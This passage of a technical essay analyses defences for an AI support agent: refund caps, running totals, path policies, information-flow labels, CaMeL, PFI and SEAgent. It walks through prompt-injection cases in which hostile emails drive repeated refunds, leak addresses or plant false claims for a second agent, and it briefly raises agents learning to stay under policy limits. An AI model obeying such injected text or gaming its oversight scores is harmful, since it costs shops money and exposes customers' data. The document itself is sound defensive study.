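The shop can avoid part of the problem by restricting the export function. If the query tool can answer every question about a single order, the agent needs the export function only for the few jobs that count or compare many orders, and the gate can refuse it otherwise. The shop can also reduce the number of errors that reach the model. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%, so most of their over-privileged choices were reactions to a failure. The host program could retry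 a failed query once or twice before passing the error to the model, but it shouldn't retry a refund unless the payment system rejects duplicates.

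## What permitted calls can do in combination

The €50 cap limits what the shop can lose on one refund, but not what it can lose across many. Suppose a customer ordered a kettle for €49, and her email leads the agent to refund it repeatedly. The gate applies its rules correctly and allows every call, because she wrote from the verified address, the order exists, and the amount matches the kettle's price and stays below the cap. After forty refunds, the shop has paid out €1,960 for one kettle.

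### Limits on a running total

To stop this, the gate needs the total the shop has already paid in refunds, which no single call contains. The shop can keep this total per order, per customer or for the whole shop, and each option leaves a different gap.

| Limit | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed its price | Forty refunds for one kettle | One false claim on each of forty orders |
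| €100 per customer in 30 days | One customer with many orders | False claims from many accounts |
| €300 for the whole shop in 24 hours | A large loss in one day | A loss of €9,000 over 30 days |

The limits work best together. Under the last limit, which applies to total refunds, six refunds of €49 go through for a total of €294, but the gate holds the seventh because it would raise the total to €343. An employee should then decide whether to approve it, because a faulty batch of kettles could produce seven honest claims in a day.

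The total must cover the previous 24 hours, not the calendar day. Otherwise an attacker could claim €300 just before midnight and another €300 just after. The gate also has to reserve each amount before it checks the next call. If the total is €260 and two copies of the agent each propose €40 at once, both calls could pass the check, and the shop would pay €340.

### Three permissions that leak data together

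A running total doesn't help against a leak, because one email can be enough to leak the data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can control, and a way to send information out.

The support agent has all three capabilities, since it may read customers' emails, query orders and reply. An attacker can send an email that appears to be about a parcel but tells the agent to look up the latest orders and list their delivery addresses in its reply. The rule that replies go only to the customer who wrote does not prevent this, because the attacker is that customer. The manifest lets the query tool show 20 orders at a time, so fifty such emails could collect a thousand addresses.

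Taking away any one of the three abilities would prevent the leak, but the shop needs them all. Without the emails the agent has no work, without the orders it can't say when a parcel will arrive, and without the reply tool an employee has to send every answer. The shop can instead limit queries to the verified sender's own orders, so that the attacker could obtain only his own address.

Willison's test is useful because a developer can apply it to a list of tools before the agent runs. It is also coarse, since almost any assistant that can read and answer its owner's email will fail it. And because it covers only leaks, it would have missed the forty refunds, which required hostile text and a payment tool but no private data.

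### Rules over a whole path

The refund limit and the leak both depend on what happened before the current call. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. They call the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task its path:

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each step s records the kind of step, what went in and what came out. A step can be a call to the language model, a call to a tool, or a handover to another agent. Before the next step s* runs, each policy π calculates a score from four inputs:

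π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is its path so far, and Σ is a record that all of the organisation's agents share. The score is the probability that running s* would break the policy. A policy must give the same score for the same inputs so that an auditor can recalculate it.

The per-call rules of the shop's gate are a special case that leaves the path out. The refund cap, for instance, is

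π_cap = 1 if s* is a refund of more than €50, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary list of permitted tools is narrower still, since it also ignores the arguments of the call s*. According to Kaptein and colleagues, instructions in the prompt aren't a case at all, because they make some paths less likely but don't evaluate any of them.

The shop's two new rules need the other inputs:

π_total = 1 if s* is a refund and the refunds of the last 24 hours in Σ, plus the amount of s*, exceed €300, and 0 otherwise.

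π_leak = 1 if s* is a reply to customer c, and P contains both an outside email and a query result with someone else's order, and 0 otherwise.

The total must be in Σ because the agent handles each email as a separate task with its own path. The leak rule can use P alone. The condition about an outside email is always true for the support agent, but it matters when an employee can also give the agent tasks.

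Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, and updating them as it works. The gate then doesn't have to search the whole path at every step. The shop would need to keep the running total and a list of the customers whose orders the agent has opened.

The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many attacks such policies would stop or how much useful work they would block. It describes an existing product from Kyvvu, where two of the three researchers work. That product updates its shared record with a delay, which could let through violations such as the two simultaneous refunds of €40 when many agents act at once.

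The scores are a further weakness. The framework combines them into the probability that a step breaks at least one policy:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block a step that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that current scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities. The shop avoids both problems by using only rules that give 0 or 1.

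One of the paper's example policies also needs tightening, because it lets a high-risk agent take an external action if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in the path. One approval would then permit every later external action in the task, whereas each of the shop's approvals covers a single call.

A path policy can check only the steps exposed to it, so the operating system still has to limit what scripts do. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the policies. They considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile, because an agent that could see its own scores might learn to stay just below each limit. Anthropic has observed that more capable models find more ways around restrictions, which suggests that the assumption will become less reliable.

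### Labels that travel with the data

The leak rule can also block replies that leak nothing. Suppose a customer asks whether anyone else has reported a cracked kettle. The agent looks through the orders, finds 12 similar complaints and writes that there have been others. The reply contains nobody's address, but π_leak blocks it because the agent opened other people's orders. The path records that the agent read the data but not whether any of it reached the reply.

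Information-flow control tracks the data instead. Software labels each piece of data with how far to trust its source and who may receive it. Anything computed from several pieces gets the lowest level of trust among them and may go only to people allowed to receive every piece. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) credits Dorothy Denning with showing in 1976 that an ordered set of labels can express such policies.

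| Data | Trust | Who outside the shop may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's email | Low | Anna |
| Anna's order | High | Anna |
| Ben's order | High | Ben |
| A text based on all three | Low | Nobody |

The last row follows because no one is on both Anna's list and Ben's. Separately, the text has low trust, so it shouldn't determine a payment, even one that stays inside the shop.

If the shop applied these labels strictly, they would also block the harmless answer about cracked kettles, because the number 12 comes from other customers' orders. The shop can allow that answer by using declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label. A small program could count the complaints and release only the total, and only if it is at least five, so that nobody can identify a person from it.

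Labelling is much harder with a language model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can see which inputs a result depends on. Every word of a model's input may affect every word of its output, so if the input includes one hostile email, everything the model writes from then on has to carry the email's label, including its choice of the next tool. An auditor can read a provenance graph afterwards to find likely causes, but labels are needed for a decision before the call runs, so they have to cover every possible influence.

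### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Three systems from 2025 respond by keeping untrusted text out of the part of the agent that chooses the tools.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program that fixes the order of the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks the policies before each call.

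The shop would use its standing procedure as the trusted request, since the customer's email can't be trusted. The program would read the email, have the quarantined model extract an order number, look up that order and reply to the sender. An instruction in the email to list other people's addresses could change the extracted number, but it couldn't add another query to the program.

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, however, it completed about a quarter fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. That seems likely for tasks whose steps are clear from the start, but less so when the next step depends on a document's contents.

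A fixed program also leaves open which values are passed to its calls. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, found that a hostile message could still change an argument of a planned call, so that the intended action benefited the wrong person. CaMeL's policies can refuse a value from an untrusted source, but a user who asks the agent to take a value from a message has authorised that flow.

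*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which labels data while the agent runs and hides selected information from the planning model. The paper reports that FIDES securely completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks, with a modest loss of completed work. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or computes from a secret, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the support agent answered only when a neighbour had an open order, its silence would reveal something about the neighbour's orders even though no labelled data had left the shop.

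### What Prompt Flow Integrity costs

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, report their losses in more detail. Their system, PFI, splits the agent into a trusted part with full rights and an untrusted part with few or none. When a tool returns untrusted text, the trusted part receives only a placeholder such as #DATA0. It can pass the placeholder to a tool, and PFI then substitutes the real text. If the text has to be read, the untrusted part reads it and returns its answer as another placeholder.

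PFI alerts the user when a placeholder is about to enter a privileged call or the final answer, and when the trusted part is about to follow instructions found in untrusted text. The alert includes the text, its source and its intended use. The alerts also cover attacks that contain no instruction. A false installation guide on a website, for example, merely answers the user's question, but an agent that follows it may install malware.

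The researchers tested PFI with GPT-4o on 97 AgentDojo tasks, some of which they had modified, and on 19 tasks with a computer's files.

| | AgentDojo | File tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without PFI | 81.4% | 89.5% |
| Tasks completed with PFI | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| Tasks with a successful attack, without PFI | 81.4% | 100% |
| Tasks with a successful attack, with PFI | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts per task with PFI | 1.5 | 1.1 |

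With PFI, the agent completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks on both sets. Most of the loss came from model mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks, across four models, that the ordinary agent completed and PFI did not. In three-quarters of them, the trusted part had misused the placeholders or asked the untrusted part a poor question. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may handle placeholders better. On AgentDojo, PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

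The zero attack success rates warrant more caution, because the test counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI alerted the user. In practice, the user has to read the alert and refuse, and approval fatigue would let some attacks through. PFI also depends on someone deciding correctly which sources to trust, and the researchers set the trust policies by hand for the tests.

At the shop, the order number comes from the customer's email, so by default PFI would raise an alert for every order query and every refund. The shop can reduce these alerts by using the email's number only to search for an order. The program then takes the price and the owner from the database, which the shop has marked as trusted, and the gate checks that the owner is the sender. The email still determines which order the agent looks at, but not the amount or recipient of the refund.

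### Labels on tools instead of data

Ji and colleagues chose a simpler method in January 2026. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that the programs under them can't change. It labels each tool once, according to what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the calls and messages and compares it with forbidden patterns. One of them, in plain words, is:

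refuse tool B if an external tool with unfiltered results came earlier in the chain, and B changes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

Another policy blocks sending an email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. These are path policies like π_leak, but they refer to kinds of tools, so the administrator doesn't need a new rule for every tool.

No attack in AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, whereas 39.1% succeeded against the same agent without protection. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another set of prompt injections. The tests of useful work are less convincing because they used different tasks from the attack tests. On API-Bank, a collection of dialogues that require tools, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. For tasks with two tools, it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. On a benchmark with several agents, SEAgent matched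 or beat the unprotected system on most measures, but the researchers had switched off the security rules because the simulated tools had no labels. That result therefore shows only that the rest of SEAgent does little harm to performance.

The rule above would refuse every refund by the shop's agent, because its email tool returns unfiltered outside text and a refund is at least moderately sensitive. The rule on emails could refuse every reply the agent tries to send after looking at an order. SEAgent can also ask the user instead of refusing, and the user may then allow the pattern permanently. At the shop, legitimate refunds and the attack follow the same pattern of reading an email and then paying a refund, so a permanent exception would remove the protection altogether.

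Attack rates from different papers are hard to compare. Two teams tested IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, on AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues found that 0.8% of attacks succeeded, while Kim and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in 72.2% of tasks. Kim's team had added attacks that plant false information, and counted a task as compromised if any kind of attack worked.

### Permissions spread over two agents

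The shop might try to solve the problem by dividing the work between two agents. The support agent can refund up to €50 by itself, and a finance agent that never reads customers' emails approves larger refunds. Each agent's permissions look reasonable when reviewed separately.

Parisel proposes a way to find dangerous combinations before the agents run. Least privilege limits what one agent can access. Least autonomy, as he calls his principle, also limits what an agent can bring about through the agents it influences. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep only the important arrows, the method measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

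d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for the more sensitive resource. An arrow between agents U and V that share a resource counts if the greatest distance between anything U writes and anything V reads reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. If the agents exchange messages, all their permissions count.

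The method then looks for three combinations:

- U can approve V's access to something, and U can influence V.
- U can approve V's access to something, and V can influence U.
- U can influence V, and together they reach two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

At the shop, the permissions are as follows.

| | Support agent | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Customers' emails, approvals | Table of claims, bank balance |
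| Writes | Table of claims, approved refunds | Approvals |

The emails and the table of claims belong to customer service, and the other resources belong to finance. Both departments are at depth 1. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distance between two resources is 1.75 × 2⁻³ = 0.22 if they are in the same department and 1.75 × 2⁻¹ = 0.875 if they are in different departments. The shop sets the threshold at 0.5, so only influence between departments counts.

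The support agent writes the table of claims, and the finance agent reads it. The distance between that table and the bank balance is the greatest, at 0.875, so there is an arrow from the support agent to the finance agent. The finance agent also approves the support agent's larger refunds. This is the middle combination on the list, in which the agent that requests access can influence the one that grants it. A hostile email could lead the support agent to record that the carrier has confirmed the loss of a €400 coffee machine. The finance agent would approve the claim based on that entry, and the support agent would pay it.

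The method also finds the first combination, because the support agent reads the approvals and the distance again crosses departments. However, the shop meant approvals to work this way, so a match justifies reviewing a design but doesn't prove it unsafe.

The shop could have the finance agent take only the order number from the table and ask the carrier directly. This would remove most of the danger, but the arrow would remain, because the method records only that two agents share a table, not what it may contain. Parisel lists similar limits. The model does not represent time or order, and it counts reading a file as no further away than deleting it. He illustrates the method with an invented company and reports no test on a real one. The calculation takes little computing power, with fewer than a million comparisons for 50 agents with 20 permissions each.

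An analysis of permissions can't show which combinations agents use, so path policies are still needed at runtime. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then hands a task to a trading agent, the violation may not appear in either agent's own path, but the shared record Σ can reveal it. SEAgent's graph also includes messages between agents. In a demonstration, SEAgent stopped an untrusted search agent that had asked a trusted agent to unlock the front door. The demonstration covered only one scenario because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for such attacks.

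### Spreading labels, split histories and meaning

Labels tend to spread. If each step has an independent 20% chance of bringing in untrusted text, the chance that an agent's context is still free of it after ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Once untrusted text is in the context, a strict policy blocks nearly everything that matters. Placeholders slow the spread, and checks against a database can restore trust in individual values, but someone has to design each check.

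The easier response is to relabel the source. SEAgent produced two false alarms in a test of 214 tasks, both when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both, as Ji and colleagues remark, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use it to reach the same tools.

Long histories cause the opposite problem, because software may lose the connection between two events. SEAgent clears its graph after each exchange with the user, since otherwise an old web search would make every later action look suspicious. It keeps past results in a separate store and restores their connections when the agent uses them again. Without such records, an agent could later treat its own summary of a hostile email as trustworthy. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory in which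 every item keeps the label of its source. This works only if all of the agent's notes go through that memory, and it can't cover a history split between companies. If a customer claims compensation for the same lost parcel from both the shop and the carrier, neither company's records show both payments.

Other harms can't be detected from totals, labels or paths. A customer writes that her kettle has a hairline crack and asks whether she can still use it. The agent looks up her order, finds the product description and replies that the kettle is safe. It has read no other customer's data, written only to her and paid nothing. To stop that reply, a person or an automated check has to interpret it and recognize that boiling water in a cracked kettle is dangerous.
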